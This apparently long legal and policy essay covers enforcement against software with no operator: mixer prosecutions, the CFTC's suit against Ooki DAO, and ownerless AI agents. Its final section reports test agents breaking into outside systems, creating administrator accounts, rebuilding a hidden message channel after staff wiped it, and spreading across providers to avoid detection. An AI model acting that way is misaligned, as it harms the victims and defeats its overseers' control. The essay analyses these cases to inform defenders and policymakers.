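### Washington's change of policy

The Justice Department had changed its position before Storm's trial began. On 7 April 2025 Todd Blanche, then the deputy attorney general, told prosecutors in a memo to end "regulation by prosecution" of digital assets. He wrote that the department would stop pursuing mixers for what their users did. He also disbanded the national cryptocurrency team, some of whose members had prosecuted Sterlingov.

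In August 2025, two weeks after the verdict, Matthew Galeotti, the acting head of the department's criminal division, told an industry meeting that developers of "neutral tools" who had no criminal intent shouldn't be held responsible when other people misuse them. He said the department wouldn't approve *new* charges under the third ground of Section 1960 if the software was truly decentralised and no third party had custody and control of users' assets.

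That description fits Tornado Cash's pools rather well. Yet the department defended Storm's conviction and then asked to retry him on the other two charges. The two positions are compatible if Storm had criminal intent, which prosecutors allege and the first jury couldn't agree on. But a developer who reads both the speech and the court filings has little reason to feel safe. Prosecutors can also charge most federal crimes for at least five years afterwards, so a later administration could abandon the policy and prosecute developers for what they do today.

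FinCEN has also retreated, withdrawing its October 2023 proposal to make banks and exchanges report any transaction they suspected of involving a foreign mixer. The rule would have put pressure on intermediaries without requiring proof of what a developer intended, but it would also have marked every lawful user as suspicious.

Only Congress can give developers lasting protection. Under the CLARITY Act, a bill on cryptocurrency markets that the House of Representatives passed in July 2025, developers who can't control users' assets wouldn't count as money transmitters. Another bill, the Promoting Innovation in Blockchain Development Act, would amend Section 1960 itself so that it covers only people who have that control. Prosecutors could then no longer use the basis of Storm's conviction against future defendants, but they could still charge developers with money laundering if they could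 prove intent.

### Did the prosecutions change what developers do?

The prosecutions didn't stop the pools, which kept running through both trials and took more deposits in July 2026 than in any earlier month. None of the founders could have switched the pools off, so the prosecutions could only punish the founders and serve as a warning to others.

Some of those people heeded the warning. Within ten days of the Samourai arrests, the company behind Wasabi Wallet, a rival bitcoin app, announced that it would close its mixing server. At about the same time, the French company ACINQ withdrew its bitcoin wallet, Phoenix, from American app stores. Phoenix is an ordinary payment app, not a mixer, so the prosecution had also scared off a lawful business. ACINQ brought the app back in April 2025, after Blanche's memo. Michael Lewellen, a programmer, sued the Justice Department in January 2025, saying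 that fear of prosecution had kept him from releasing crowdfunding software he had planned.

These are individual cases, and nobody seems to have counted the projects that developers abandoned or never started. The prosecutions may be part of the reason that newer mixers, such as Privacy Pools, screen their users, but the sanctions gave the designers of these mixers the same incentive.

Developers can also learn from these cases how to avoid being prosecuted as Storm was. The evidence against him was largely that he ran a website, paid suppliers and profited from a token, so a cautious developer might publish the code and do none of these things. The software would then have no maintainer who could fix it or cooperate with the police. Other developers may hide their identities. After the Samourai arrests, anonymous programmers released a new version of the app, called Ashigaru, and restored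 its mixing service.

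## CFTC v. Ooki DAO: suing a group with no registered members

Tom Bean and Kyle Kistner, two software entrepreneurs from Georgia, worked under their own names, unlike the anonymous programmers behind Ashigaru. In August 2021 they gave control of their trading software to a DAO to keep regulators away from it. A year later the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American derivatives markets, sued the DAO. It was the first DAO to face a US court over alleged lawbreaking, according to CoinDesk's *‘Fear’ May Be Keeping Ooki DAO From Mounting Defense Against CFTC* (2022).

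### Handing over the keys

The founders' company, bZeroX, had run the software since June 2019. Customers used it to bet on cryptocurrency prices with borrowed money. The CFTC's *Order Instituting Proceedings* (2022) gives the example of a bet that ether will rise against DAI, a dollar stablecoin. The customer deposited collateral in a smart contract. The contract borrowed DAI from a pool that other users had funded, exchanged it for ether elsewhere, locked up the ether and gave the customer a token representing the bet. At five times leverage, the customer gained $5 for every $1 that ether rose. If ether fell, the contract kept enough of the collateral to cover the loss.

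In the United States, a business that offers such bets to ordinary customers generally has to register with the CFTC and check who its customers are. bZeroX did neither, and its website advertised the lack of identity checks as an advantage. By August 2021 it had collected about $550,000 in fees.

Unlike Tornado Cash's pools, these contracts had administrator keys. Whoever held the keys could change the code, pause trading or move customers' funds, and bZeroX had used them several times to pause trading after thefts. On 23 August 2021 the founders transferred the keys to the DAO, whose token holders would decide by vote how to use them. Kistner told users on a public call that this would make the business "future-proof". If regulators asked the founders to comply, he said, there would be "nothing we can really do because we've given it all to the community".

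The transfer changed little in practice. Customers made the same bets and paid the same fees, which now went to the DAO's treasury. The day after the transfer, Bean and Kistner proposed a budget for marketing, development and legal costs, which the token holders approved. In December the token holders voted to rename the group Ooki DAO. Many people now formally shared control, but the founders still held tokens, made proposals and promoted the software.

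On 22 September 2022 the CFTC announced a settlement with bZeroX and its founders, Bean and Kistner, and sued the DAO itself. They agreed to pay $250,000 and to stop taking part in the DAO, without admitting or denying the CFTC's findings. In its announcement, the CFTC (2022) accused the founders of telling users that the DAO would be "enforcement-proof". It held them responsible for the period before the transfer because they had controlled the company. For the period afterwards, it held them responsible on a new ground, that they were members of the DAO who had voted.

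### Lawsuit by help chat

A plaintiff must formally notify a defendant before a lawsuit can go ahead, a step called service of process. Ooki DAO had no office, postal address or officers, so the CFTC sent the papers through the help chat on the DAO's website and posted a notice in its online forum. William Orrick (2022), a federal judge in San Francisco, ruled on 3 October that this was enough.

Four groups that were not parties to the case then filed friend-of-the-court briefs to advise the judge, objecting to the suit: the DeFi Education Fund; LeXpunK, a group of lawyers and programmers; and the venture capital firms Paradigm and Andreessen Horowitz. Seira (2022), a Paradigm lawyer, wrote in *Paradigm Files Amicus Brief in CFTC Action Against "Ooki DAO"* that the suit "seems designed to go unopposed". Schwartz (2022) reported in *The obscure DAO at the center of a case* that another Paradigm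 employee compared using the help chat to throwing a subpoena into the middle of Union Square.

The groups' best objection was that the CFTC did know some token holders, because it had settled with two of them, Bean and Kistner, on the day it sued. Baker McKenzie (2022), a law firm, reports that Orrick first heard at a December hearing that the CFTC knew of token holders in the United States. He ordered the CFTC to serve Bean and Kistner as well. Their lawyer accepted the papers, but only for them as individuals, and their settlement barred them from making proposals or voting, so they couldn't act for the DAO.

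Orrick gave his full reasons on 20 December in the *Order Concluding That Service Has Been Achieved* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2022). For twenty years, courts had let plaintiffs serve a business by email if it offered no other way to reach it, and he saw service through the help chat and forum as an extension of that practice. The DAO also clearly knew about the suit, since members discussed it in the forum and held an informal vote on how to respond, and the DAO's Twitter account commented on it.

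Orrick is convincing on this point. The traditional last resort is a notice in a newspaper, which defendants rarely see. But notifying Ooki DAO online worked because it had a busy forum and wanted customers to contact it. A group with no website or public place to talk would be much harder to notify.

### Is a DAO a group of people?

The four groups also argued that nobody could sue Ooki DAO, because it was a technology and suing it was like suing the internet. Orrick replied that the CFTC was suing the people who controlled the software by voting. The CFTC could have sued bZeroX for what it did with the keys while it had them, and could sue the group that took them over on the same basis.

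Orrick concluded that the group was an unincorporated association. In California that means two or more people who have joined by mutual consent for a common lawful purpose. They must also use a common name, and fairness must require a court to recognise them as a legal entity. The federal definition is similar but doesn't require the purpose to be lawful, and he found that the DAO met both definitions.

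Paradigm objected that people who vote differently, or not at all, haven't consented to anything together. Orrick answered that the test concerns consent to join, not agreement on every decision, and that holders who didn't want a vote could sell their tokens. Andreessen Horowitz cited California decisions holding that street gangs aren't unincorporated associations because they have no lawful purpose. The comparison failed because running a commodity exchange is legal if the exchange follows the rules. The DAO had also voted to repay members who lost money in a theft, and the DeFi Education Fund conceded that this was lawful.

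On fairness, Orrick wrote that the complaint alleged the software was operating without registration, and that "someone must be responsible". This is the weakest step in his argument, since it doesn't show that the token holders are responsible. Their control of the keys is a much better reason to hold them responsible.

### Why nobody came to court

Ooki DAO could probably have afforded a lawyer. CoinDesk cites an estimate that it had over $3 million, though much of that was in its own tokens. Blockworks' *CFTC Legally Served Ooki DAO via Website Help Bot, Court Rules* reports that about 1,200 addresses held the DAO's token and that a voting website listed 103 members.

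The CFTC had said that voting made a person a member, so a vote to defend the DAO could expose anyone who took part to liability. In October 2022, a proposal to set up a legal defence fund and block American users failed with no votes for or against. A second attempt had three votes in favour when CoinDesk reported on it. The binding vote that followed had received two votes when Schwartz wrote about it.

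Going to court would have been riskier still. Jason Civalleri, a lawyer quoted in Blockworks' *Ooki DAO loses to CFTC after refusal to contest case*, points out that anyone who appeared for the DAO would have identified themselves as a member and might have become personally liable. That person would have taken most of the risk, while every token holder would have benefited from a win.

Judge Orrick called the DAO's absence a "strategic decision". The law firm Kramer Levin considers it a collective action problem, in which nobody had enough reason to step forward, and doubts that anyone could have spoken for the whole group. This better explains why no individual appeared. But the DAO could still act when it was safer to do so, and in mid-October it blocked American visitors from its website.

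### What the default judgment decided

Ooki DAO never responded to the suit, so Judge Orrick ruled without a trial on 8 June 2023. He found in the *Order Granting Motion for Default Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2023) that the DAO had offered illegal leveraged trades, acted as an unregistered broker and failed to check its customers' identities. He imposed the statutory penalty of $214,514 for each violation, or $643,542 in total.

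The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Judgment* (2023) also permanently bars the DAO from trading in CFTC-regulated markets and from registering with the CFTC. It orders the DAO to take down its trading pages. US companies that host those pages or manage their domain names must remove what they can as soon as they have notice of the judgment, keep their records, and tell the CFTC about any other site the DAO runs. The order doesn't cover hosting companies abroad. A US company that ignored Judge Orrick's order would be defying a court, whereas the registries that blocked Conficker's domains had mostly acted voluntarily.

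The outside groups objected that the CFTC had not asked for the website's removal in its complaint. Orrick replied that the CFTC had asked him to stop the trading, and that closing the website "may be the only way of ensuring the permanent injunction has any effect". This fits poorly with his earlier reasoning that the DAO was responsible because its members controlled the keys. Those keys could pause trading altogether, yet the judgment doesn't expressly tell the token holders to use them. Perhaps nobody expected the group to vote to shut itself down after it had ignored the lawsuit.

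The CFTC (2023) called the ruling "precedent-setting" and said it should be a wake-up call for anyone using a DAO to avoid the law. Lawyers quoted in DL News' *Feds grab win against Ooki DAO* disagreed, because other courts don't have to follow a default judgment. Other judges may still find Orrick's reasoning persuasive, particularly on whether a DAO is an association. That question got a reasonably serious test because four well-funded groups had argued against him on it.

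Judge Orrick barely examined the facts, because in a default judgment the judge assumes that the plaintiff's properly stated allegations are true. He declined to adopt the CFTC's proposed "findings of fact" as his own. He wrote that the founders had admitted operating the platform unlawfully, although they had settled without admitting anything. He also accepted the CFTC's allegation that the violations were continuing, which the agency had made before the DAO blocked American users.

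The allegation may well have remained true, because such blocks are easy to evade. In a case against the trading company Opyn later that year, the CFTC (2023) found that blocking American internet addresses hadn't been enough to keep Americans out. But nobody examined how well Ooki's block worked.

### After the judgment

There seems to be no public record that anyone paid the penalty. The founders were the obvious people to collect it from, but they had already settled. Kramer Levin thought whoever held the keys to the treasury was probably outside the United States and wouldn't pay voluntarily. It suggested the CFTC might be satisfied with getting the website removed and deterring others.

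The judgment gave the CFTC a way to close the website through American companies, but no published account seems to confirm whether or when it closed. As Kramer Levin points out, closing it wouldn't have stopped the contracts. Tornado Cash's mixer also kept running after it lost its website. No one appears to have published a comparison of trading before and after the judgment.

The token kept trading for at least a year after the judgment. CryptoRank reports that the exchange Binance ended trading in it on 6 November 2024, along with several other tokens, after a review of performance and regulatory standards. The token's history is weak evidence of the lawsuit's effect, because by October 2022 it had already fallen 92 per cent from its December 2021 peak, in a year when most cryptocurrencies lost much of their value. The clearest effect on the DAO's behaviour came before the judgment, when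 it blocked American users within about a month of being sued.

### Who owes the money?

The CFTC argued that anyone who voted with Ooki tokens, on any subject, became a member of the association. Because the DAO was run for profit, the CFTC applied partnership law, under which members are personally liable for the group's debts. This liability is usually "joint and several", so a creditor can collect the whole sum from one member, who must then recover the others' shares from them. *Economic DAO Governance* (2024) concludes that Ooki's token holders most likely owe the penalty on these terms.

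Summer Mersinger, one of the CFTC's five commissioners, objected to holding token holders liable because they had voted (*Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Summer K. Mersinger*, 2022). She gave the example of two token holders, only one of whom votes, once, on something unrelated to the law. The voter would be liable for everything the DAO does wrong, and the other holder would not. Even a holder who voted for the DAO to obey the law would take on the same risk.

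Mersinger also argued that the CFTC had no authority for this rule. The Commodity Exchange Act makes people liable for someone else's violation if the violator was acting for them, if they knowingly helped, or if they controlled the violator. None of these covers a person merely because they voted. The CFTC had instead relied on state-law cases between private parties, including one about a broken leg. Mersinger agreed that the DAO had to obey the law. She would have charged the founders with aiding and abetting the DAO's violations, because they set it up to continue an illegal business and kept promoting it.

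Her approach is better for founders, since it depends on what they knew and did. It would be less useful against a DAO whose founders are unknown or have left. But she is right that the CFTC's rule discourages voting, which could make enforcement harder. The investment firm Haun Ventures warns in *New Rules for a New Thing* that many DAOs need a minimum turnout to change their software. If enough holders stop voting, nobody can change the software to fix a flaw or obey a court order, so enforcement could leave it under nobody's control.

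Orrick defined membership even more broadly. He wrote that people who hold tokens but never vote also seem to belong to the DAO, because the purpose of holding a token is to be able to vote. He noted that nobody had suggested another reason to him, though many people surely hold tokens hoping to sell them for more. He attributed this definition to the CFTC, although its complaint counted only holders who voted. His definition would treat Mersinger's two token holders alike, since both would be members.

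Members may not have to pay, however. Orrick was deciding only whether the CFTC had served the DAO properly, and he doubted that the CFTC could make individual holders pay a sum it sought from the treasury. *Open Problems in DAOs* (2023) lists how a court would impose such a judgment on members as an unresolved question.

Private plaintiffs have tested the partnership theory more directly. In November 2021 a thief stole about $55 million in cryptocurrency from users of the software, then still called bZx. Some of the victims sued the DAO and its members for negligence in *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO*. Under California law, people who run a for-profit business together as co-owners are general partners, even if they never meant to form a partnership. In March 2023 a federal judge in San Diego let the case proceed on that basis, because the victims had plausibly alleged that token holders governed the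 business and could share its profits.

*Samuels v. Lido DAO* concerned Lido, a service that pools customers' ether to earn rewards for helping to run Ethereum. Andrew Samuels lost money on Lido's tokens and sued, alleging that they were unregistered securities sold illegally. In November 2024 Vince Chhabria, a federal judge in San Francisco, ruled that Samuels had plausibly alleged that Lido was a partnership. He also let the claims proceed against three investors, Paradigm, Andreessen Horowitz and Dragonfly, because Samuels alleged that they had helped run Lido. He dismissed the claims against a fourth, Robot Ventures, whose alleged role went little beyond investing.

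Paradigm and Andreessen Horowitz had warned Orrick about this kind of liability two years earlier. Chhabria distinguished investors who help run a DAO from those who only put in money, which is closer to the CFTC's view than to Orrick's. Neither private ruling settled who must pay, because the judges decided only whether the claims could go ahead if the allegations were true. But these cases may worry investors more than the Ooki judgment did, because a plaintiff can find a venture capital firm and collect from it.

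### Giving a DAO a legal form

DAOs can protect their members by adopting a "legal wrapper", a legal form such as a company or association. *When is a DAO Decentralized?* (2023) explains that most jurisdictions may treat an unregistered DAO as a general partnership. A wrapper also lets the DAO sign ordinary contracts and handle its taxes.

Wyoming has allowed DAOs to register as limited liability companies since 2021. In July 2024 it added another legal form, the decentralized unincorporated nonprofit association, which needs at least 100 members. The association can own property and be sued in its own name, and its members aren't liable for its debts merely because they belong to it. It may run a business, but it must generally use the income for its common purpose and can't pay dividends. Token holders of Uniswap, one of the largest decentralized exchanges, voted to adopt this form in 2025.

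A wrapper gives an enforcer a defendant that can receive court papers, hire a lawyer and pay a fine from its treasury, but the enforcer mostly loses the power to collect from individual members. That is a good exchange when a DAO wants to do business openly. However, a wrapper doesn't replace any licence the business needs, so it would not have made Ooki's trading legal. Founders who choose a DAO to avoid regulators would also have little reason to register a wrapper.

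### CFTC policy since 2025

In April 2025 Caroline Pham, then the CFTC's acting chair, told its staff to follow the Justice Department's new policy on digital assets. Under that policy, prosecutors shouldn't charge someone for failing to register unless the person knew of the requirement and wilfully broke it. In September 2025 the CFTC and the Securities and Exchange Commission said they would consider exemptions for trading through decentralised protocols, including leveraged trading of the kind Ooki offered.

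Bean and Kistner might have been charged even under the new policy, given what Kistner said on the public call. It would be much harder to show that a token holder who voted only on the DAO's new name had wilfully broken a registration rule.

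## AI agents without an operator: which levers would still work

The CFTC could sue Ooki DAO because people ran it by voting. An AI agent might have no identifiable person running it, if whoever started it has died, lost interest or never gave a name. It seems that no authority has yet had to stop such an agent. The nearest evidence comes from 2026, when agents that AI companies were testing broke into other organisations' computers, but each of those agents had an operator who could end the run.

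### Who noticed the test agents, and who stopped them

Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and datasets, discovered a break-in in mid-July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, blamed autonomous AI agents. The company couldn't tell whose agents they were, or whether they used a hosted model, which runs on servers its provider controls, or an open-weight model, which anyone with suitable hardware can download and run.

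The agents belonged to OpenAI, which didn't know this either. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, an alert on 19 July led the company to investigate internally, and the next day it found signs that its own agents were involved.

OpenAI had missed earlier chances to intervene. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that in late May a team inside the company saw agents using the internet without permission. On-call staff looked into an alert on 27 June and let the tests continue. In early July the agents' activity crashed an internal software service, and staff rebuilt it. The rebuild also wiped out a channel the agents had been using to exchange messages, although the people in charge of the repair didn't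 realise what it was. The agents had set up a new channel by 8 July, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

Once OpenAI understood what was happening, it stopped the tests and removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. By 23 July it had locked away the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. On 29 July, ten days after the alert, it found and shut down one last version from the same family, even though these models ran on its own systems.

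OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a review of 141,006 test runs found six in which Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. The earliest incidents dated from April. Anthropic found the incidents on 23 and 24 July, and stopped all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July. Neither of the two organisations it managed to reach had noticed anything.

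PyPI, the public registry of Python software, reacted much faster. Its security systems automatically removed a malicious package about an hour after one of the agents uploaded it, though 15 computers had already run it. In another run, the model concluded that its target was real and then stopped its attack without being told to. Axios reports that Meta has also acknowledged break-ins by a model it was testing.

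Stopping these agents was fairly easy once the companies knew about them. OpenAI took about eight weeks from the first signs to notice them, and Anthropic took about three months. If an agent has no operator, only its victims and the companies it deals with can notice it, and in Anthropic's case, the victims didn't.

The main enforcement action over an agent so far also has an obvious defendant. On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in and other incidents. The complaint alleges that about 700 agents took part over two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). It also alleges that OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents, but had disclosed only 27 to the public. California accuses the company of misleading people about safety and of creating a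 public nuisance, meaning conduct that interferes with rights the whole community shares. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes OpenAI's reply that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI company has found.

*California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the state wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each by the two defendants, the total would be $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI, but it might count violations differently and reach a far higher total. California is also asking for orders that would change how OpenAI tests its models. These could matter more than the money, but they require a company that can obey them.

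### Agents with an unknown operator

At least one agent has caused trouble while its operator was unknown. In February 2026, an agent calling itself MJ Rathbun published a blog post attacking Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the Python plotting library matplotlib, after he rejected its code. The operator later came forward anonymously. By the operator's account, the agent switched between models from several companies, so no single company saw everything it did. Like Emotet, the agent had a hidden owner, who could presumably have switched it off at any time.

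Spore.fun, an experiment that began in 2024, comes closer to software that nobody controls. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026) describes how its agents hold their own cryptocurrency wallets, issue tokens to pay their running costs and create successor agents. The hardware they run on seals the wallet keys, so even the person who launched an agent can't extract them. Researchers who followed the agents saw some lineages survive and others die out as their money ran short.

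Hu and Fangting call an agent "feral" if it keeps running after its owner dies, loses the keys or, if the owner is a DAO, stops voting. The change isn't visible on the blockchain, because a dead owner's wallet looks the same as a sleeping owner's. Their paper is speculative design, which explores a problem through fiction, and they don't claim that many such agents exist.

### When an agent can pay its own way

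An agent without an owner has to get computing power from somewhere. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, set out the conditions under which it could manage this alone. Its expected income *R* over some period, such as a week, must at least equal its costs *C*:

E[*R*] ≥ *C*

The costs include running the model, renting servers, paying transaction fees and making up for failed attempts. An agent that covers these costs can still disappear when one company closes one account. To last, it also needs new copies to appear faster than anyone removes the old ones. Below, "self-funding agent" means one that meets both conditions.

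There is little evidence that agents can earn enough to cover their own running costs. Qu and colleagues cite one agent that earned about $200 in a week by publishing more than 2,000 blog posts, according to a LinkedIn post, and a model that costs about a dollar an hour to run, according to its developer's marketing. These figures concern different systems, but an agent that earned the first amount and paid the second would spend $168 a week on the model and have $32 left for everything else. Most agents that hold their own money have relied on issuing novelty cryptocurrency tokens, which stops working when buyers lose interest or a platform changes its rules.

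In a late 2025 test on real freelance projects, the best agents completed only 2.5 per cent to an acceptable standard. Models have improved a great deal since, so that figure is a poor guide to what they could earn now. Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues built RepliBench, a set of tests for self-replication, for the UK's AI Security Institute. They found that the five models they tried posed no credible threat of replicating themselves, but were improving rapidly. By October 2026 Anthropic had published research suggesting that AI models may be able to replicate themselves without access to a data centre. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites that research as a reason for urgency.

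### Why one big strike isn't enough

Suppose 1,000 copies of an agent are running and their number grows by 10 per cent a day, after subtracting the copies that fail or lose their accounts. The police and several hosting companies then remove 99 per cent of them in one coordinated strike, leaving ten. If nothing else changes, there will be 1,000 again in about 48 days.

If enforcers remove a share *f* of the copies and the rest grow at a daily rate *g*, the population returns to its original size after ln(1/(1 − *f*)) / ln(1 + *g*) days. Nobody has measured how fast such a population would grow, so the figures below are invented to show how much the growth rate matters.

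| Share removed | Copies left | Days to recover at 10% daily growth | Days to recover at 2% daily growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 24 | 116 |
| 99% | 10 | 48 | 233 |
| 99.9% | 1 | 72 | 349 |

Removing 99 per cent of an agent's copies instead of 90 per cent takes a much more thorough operation but delays recovery by only 24 days if the number of copies grows by 10 per cent a day. If making it harder for new copies to get accounts and computing power slows that growth to 2 per cent a day, recovery from each takedown takes almost five times as long.

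Enforcers can do better still if they keep removing copies after the first strike. Suppose the 10 per cent daily growth is the difference between 12 per cent new copies and 2 per cent lost. If hosts keep looking for copies and raise the loss to 15 per cent a day, the population shrinks by 3 per cent a day, and the ten survivors fall to one in about 76 days. Dutch police did roughly this with StealC when they kept hunting for its new servers after the first takedown.

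The arithmetic holds only if the copies are independent. If they all use the same wallet, model account or faulty code, a single action could stop them all.

### Model providers

An agent that uses a hosted model depends on a company that can close its account. If no other provider offers the same model, the agent must switch to a different one, which may be worse at the work that earns its money. OpenAI went further in July by locking away a model's weights so that nobody could run it.

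But a provider must first recognise the agent among its customers. The operator of MJ Rathbun made this harder by spreading the work across several companies. Qu and colleagues point out that some services sell access to models for cryptocurrency, so a provider may have little idea who is paying. Providers could pool what they know, as the domain registries did with Conficker. But the registries could compute the worm's domain names in advance, and providers have no similar way to predict which account an agent will open next.

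No provider can cut off an agent that runs an open-weight model on its own server. Once a developer publishes the weights, nobody can recall the copies, much as nobody can delete an immutable contract. In August 2026 OpenAI predicted that many other models, including open ones, would soon be as capable as those involved in the Hugging Face break-in. A developer can still withhold the weights of its next model, but that doesn't affect models already in circulation.

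Restricting open-weight models would also hinder defenders. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the break-in with hosted models, but their safeguards blocked the work because the records were full of real attack commands. It switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model it ran on its own machines. Providers could reduce this problem by approving incident responders in advance.

### Computing hosts

An AI model's weights do nothing until somebody runs them, which makes agents easier to stop than the software in the earlier cases. Ethereum's computers keep every smart contract available, and whoever uses a contract pays the fee, so an unused contract costs its developers nothing. A botnet runs on its victims' computers and electricity. A capable AI agent needs expensive processors for as long as it works, and usually somebody has to rent them to it. The agent stops when the host switches off the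 server, however much money is in its wallet, unless another copy is running elsewhere.

Hosting companies are therefore probably the most useful lever against an agent that runs an open-weight model. They already watch for unpaid bills and stolen credit cards, and Qu and colleagues suggest that they also look for unusual patterns of automated purchases. However, they can't be sure whether a program that rents servers around the clock and opens new accounts is a runaway agent or an ordinary company's software.

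Some agents run inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor whose contents even the machine's owner can't read or alter. A host can still switch off the machine without seeing inside it, though the sealing mainly makes it hard for the host to know which machine to switch off. Hu and Fangting therefore overstate the protection when they write that nobody can stop an agent sealed in this way. In *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) say these environments keep data secret and protect programs from tampering, but they attribute resistance to shutdown to blockchains.

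Enforcers would also face the problem they had with Conficker, where one uncooperative registry could leave a gap. An agent needs only one host that doesn't vet its customers, and StealC's operators found one in Virtualine. Few such hosts are likely to own many AI processors, which are expensive and easy to trace, but an agent that needs only a small model could run in more places.

If the agent doesn't need a data centre, it could spread to ordinary computers without their owners knowing. It would then be a botnet, with the same clean-up problem. If it ran quietly, the owners would have no more reason to remove it than they had to remove Conficker. But a large model slows a computer down in a way that a worm doesn't, so some owners would notice.

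### Payments and identity checks

Nobody can disable a cryptocurrency wallet itself, and as Allen and colleagues note, people can open one and move money without identifying themselves. An agent can do the same, but it has to spend the money, and the companies it pays can refuse to deal with it. A stablecoin's issuer can freeze the agent's tokens, as Circle did with Tornado Cash, and an exchange can decline to convert its coins into dollars. Most of Tornado Cash's largest relayers withdrew after the sanctions, which suggests that small businesses serving ownerless agents might also stop if serving them became legally risky.

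The effect of targeting the agents' money depends on how the copies divide it. Qu and colleagues expect early self-funding agents to share a wallet with the person who launched them, since that person usually wants the profits. Anyone who can freeze or empty such a wallet can hurt all the copies at once. If each copy has its own wallet, enforcers must find the wallets one by one, and the remaining copies can pay to replace those that are lost.

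Identity checks could prevent an agent from opening accounts. A phone number requirement delayed one of Anthropic's test agents but didn't stop it. These checks tend to be only as effective as those of the weakest service, since an agent that one company turns away can try another. An agent with money could also pay a person to pass the check for it.

Stricter checks meant to stop agents would also deny services to people who need anonymity for good reasons or have no identity papers. This is a reason to start with the services that agents need most but people rarely need, such as large rentals of AI processors.

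### Developers and users

Finding the developer matters most while the developer still has some control. A developer who shares access to the agent's wallet can withdraw the money, and one who kept a password can shut down the servers. Police who arrest the developer could obtain that access, which they couldn't get from the founders of Tornado Cash.

A developer who has given up all control of an agent can be punished but can't shut it down. Punishment may deter others with a reputation and a business to protect, but Qu and colleagues doubt that it would deter people who release agents out of ideology, malice or curiosity. They also see a commercial reason to give up control, because an agent that doesn't depend on one platform is harder for that platform to ban. The Van Loon ruling already gives smart-contract developers a reason to give up control, and it would be a mistake to create a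 similar one for developers of agents.

Botnets had no willing users apart from the criminals who rented them, but a self-funding agent needs paying customers. If it earns its money from honest work such as programming, a warning to customers might cut its income below its costs, because they can easily hire a different programmer. Warnings would do less against an agent that earns its money from fraud, because its victims don't know whom they are paying.

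Some agents can also hire people for tasks in the physical world, through websites such as RentaHuman. These workers may not know what they are contributing to. The websites are identifiable companies, though, and could check where their money comes from.

### What an agent can do that Sality couldn't

Sality's operator couldn't repair the flaws that defenders exploited, but an agent might rewrite its code, change its suppliers or look for a new source of income after each setback. As a small example, OpenAI's agents restored their message channel within a few days without being told to.

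Defenders would have even more reason to act against all of an agent's dependencies at once, as they did with Glassworm, because closing its accounts one at a time would teach it which ones to avoid.

Adapting is also risky for the agent. Qu and colleagues describe how small errors build up over long tasks and how models that modify themselves often break something that used to work. A botnet operator can test an update before sending it out, but an agent that breaks its own payment code while rewriting it may not be able to buy the computing power it needs to repair the code. More capable models will make fewer such errors, so defenders can't count on this weakness for long.

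Copies that adapt separately may also diverge, as the agents in Spore.fun did. An enforcement method that worked on one population might then not work on another.

### Would a court find a defendant?

The sanctions on Tornado Cash failed because the Fifth Circuit decided that nobody could own the mixer's pools. But a court could reasonably treat an agent on a rented server, and the agent's money, as property, because the host can delete the agent and somebody with the right passwords can take it over. The Treasury would have more trouble meeting the requirement that a foreign country or foreign national has an interest in that property, because an agent with no owner has no nationality.

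Prosecutors won a conviction against Roman Storm largely because of the business he kept running around the pools. Someone who launched an agent and walked away would leave much less evidence of that kind. The Dutch judges who convicted Alexey Pertsev thought he should have designed the mixer so that he could act against abuse, and a court could say the same about the developer of an agent with no off switch. But police would first have to identify the developer, and the agent would keep running after the conviction.

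The Ooki DAO case offers a way to sue people who control software together. If a DAO votes on what an agent does, its members may count as an association that can be sued, and a court can let the plaintiff serve them through a chat window. An agent on its own isn't an association of people, so a judgment against it wouldn't bind anybody, even though the agent could probably read the papers and might answer them.

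So far courts have focused on the company that offered the software rather than on the software itself. Blycha and colleagues cite a 2024 decision in which a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for what it had told a customer. Qu and colleagues mention a Florida judge who in 2025 allowed a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide to proceed against a chatbot's developers. Both cases were straightforward in one respect, because the companies still existed and could be sued.

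One proposal is to give agents a limited legal personality, so that people can sue them and courts can make them carry insurance. Qu and colleagues warn that this could shield the people who profit from an agent. They prefer to let the authorities freeze or seize an agent's funds while keeping anyone who deploys it or benefits from it liable. American law already allows something similar through civil forfeiture, where the government sues the property and doesn't need to convict its owner. Seizure could work well for money on an exchange or in a stablecoin, but a court order has no effect on other cryptocurrency unless somebody has the keys.

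### Plans for losing control

Several researchers have written plans for what governments should do if an AI system escapes human control. Gruetzemacher's *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) is the most detailed on how to stop a system that has already escaped. It distinguishes accidents, such as trading programs that trigger one another, from cases where an AI system actively resists control.

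For accidents, Gruetzemacher recommends circuit-breakers, automatic cut-offs like those that halt a stock exchange when prices fall too fast. PyPI's removal of the malicious package is a small real example. For a system that resists, he recommends a series of increasingly severe steps that officials must authorise and keep in place until they have confirmed that the threat is gone. The mildest steps affect at most one data centre. The next ones shut down groups of data centres or parts of the internet, and the most severe cut electricity and industrial production. He accepts that the most severe steps could disrupt food and medical supplies for billions of people, and would reserve them for a threat to humanity as a whole.

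He also distinguishes containment, which stops a system from acting freely, from neutralisation, which removes it. Copies could lie dormant on people's devices and start again when the authorities relax their measures. In these terms, the registries contained Conficker but never neutralised it. Even inside OpenAI's systems, agents in a separate test regained administrator access on 19 July with material that earlier agents left behind.

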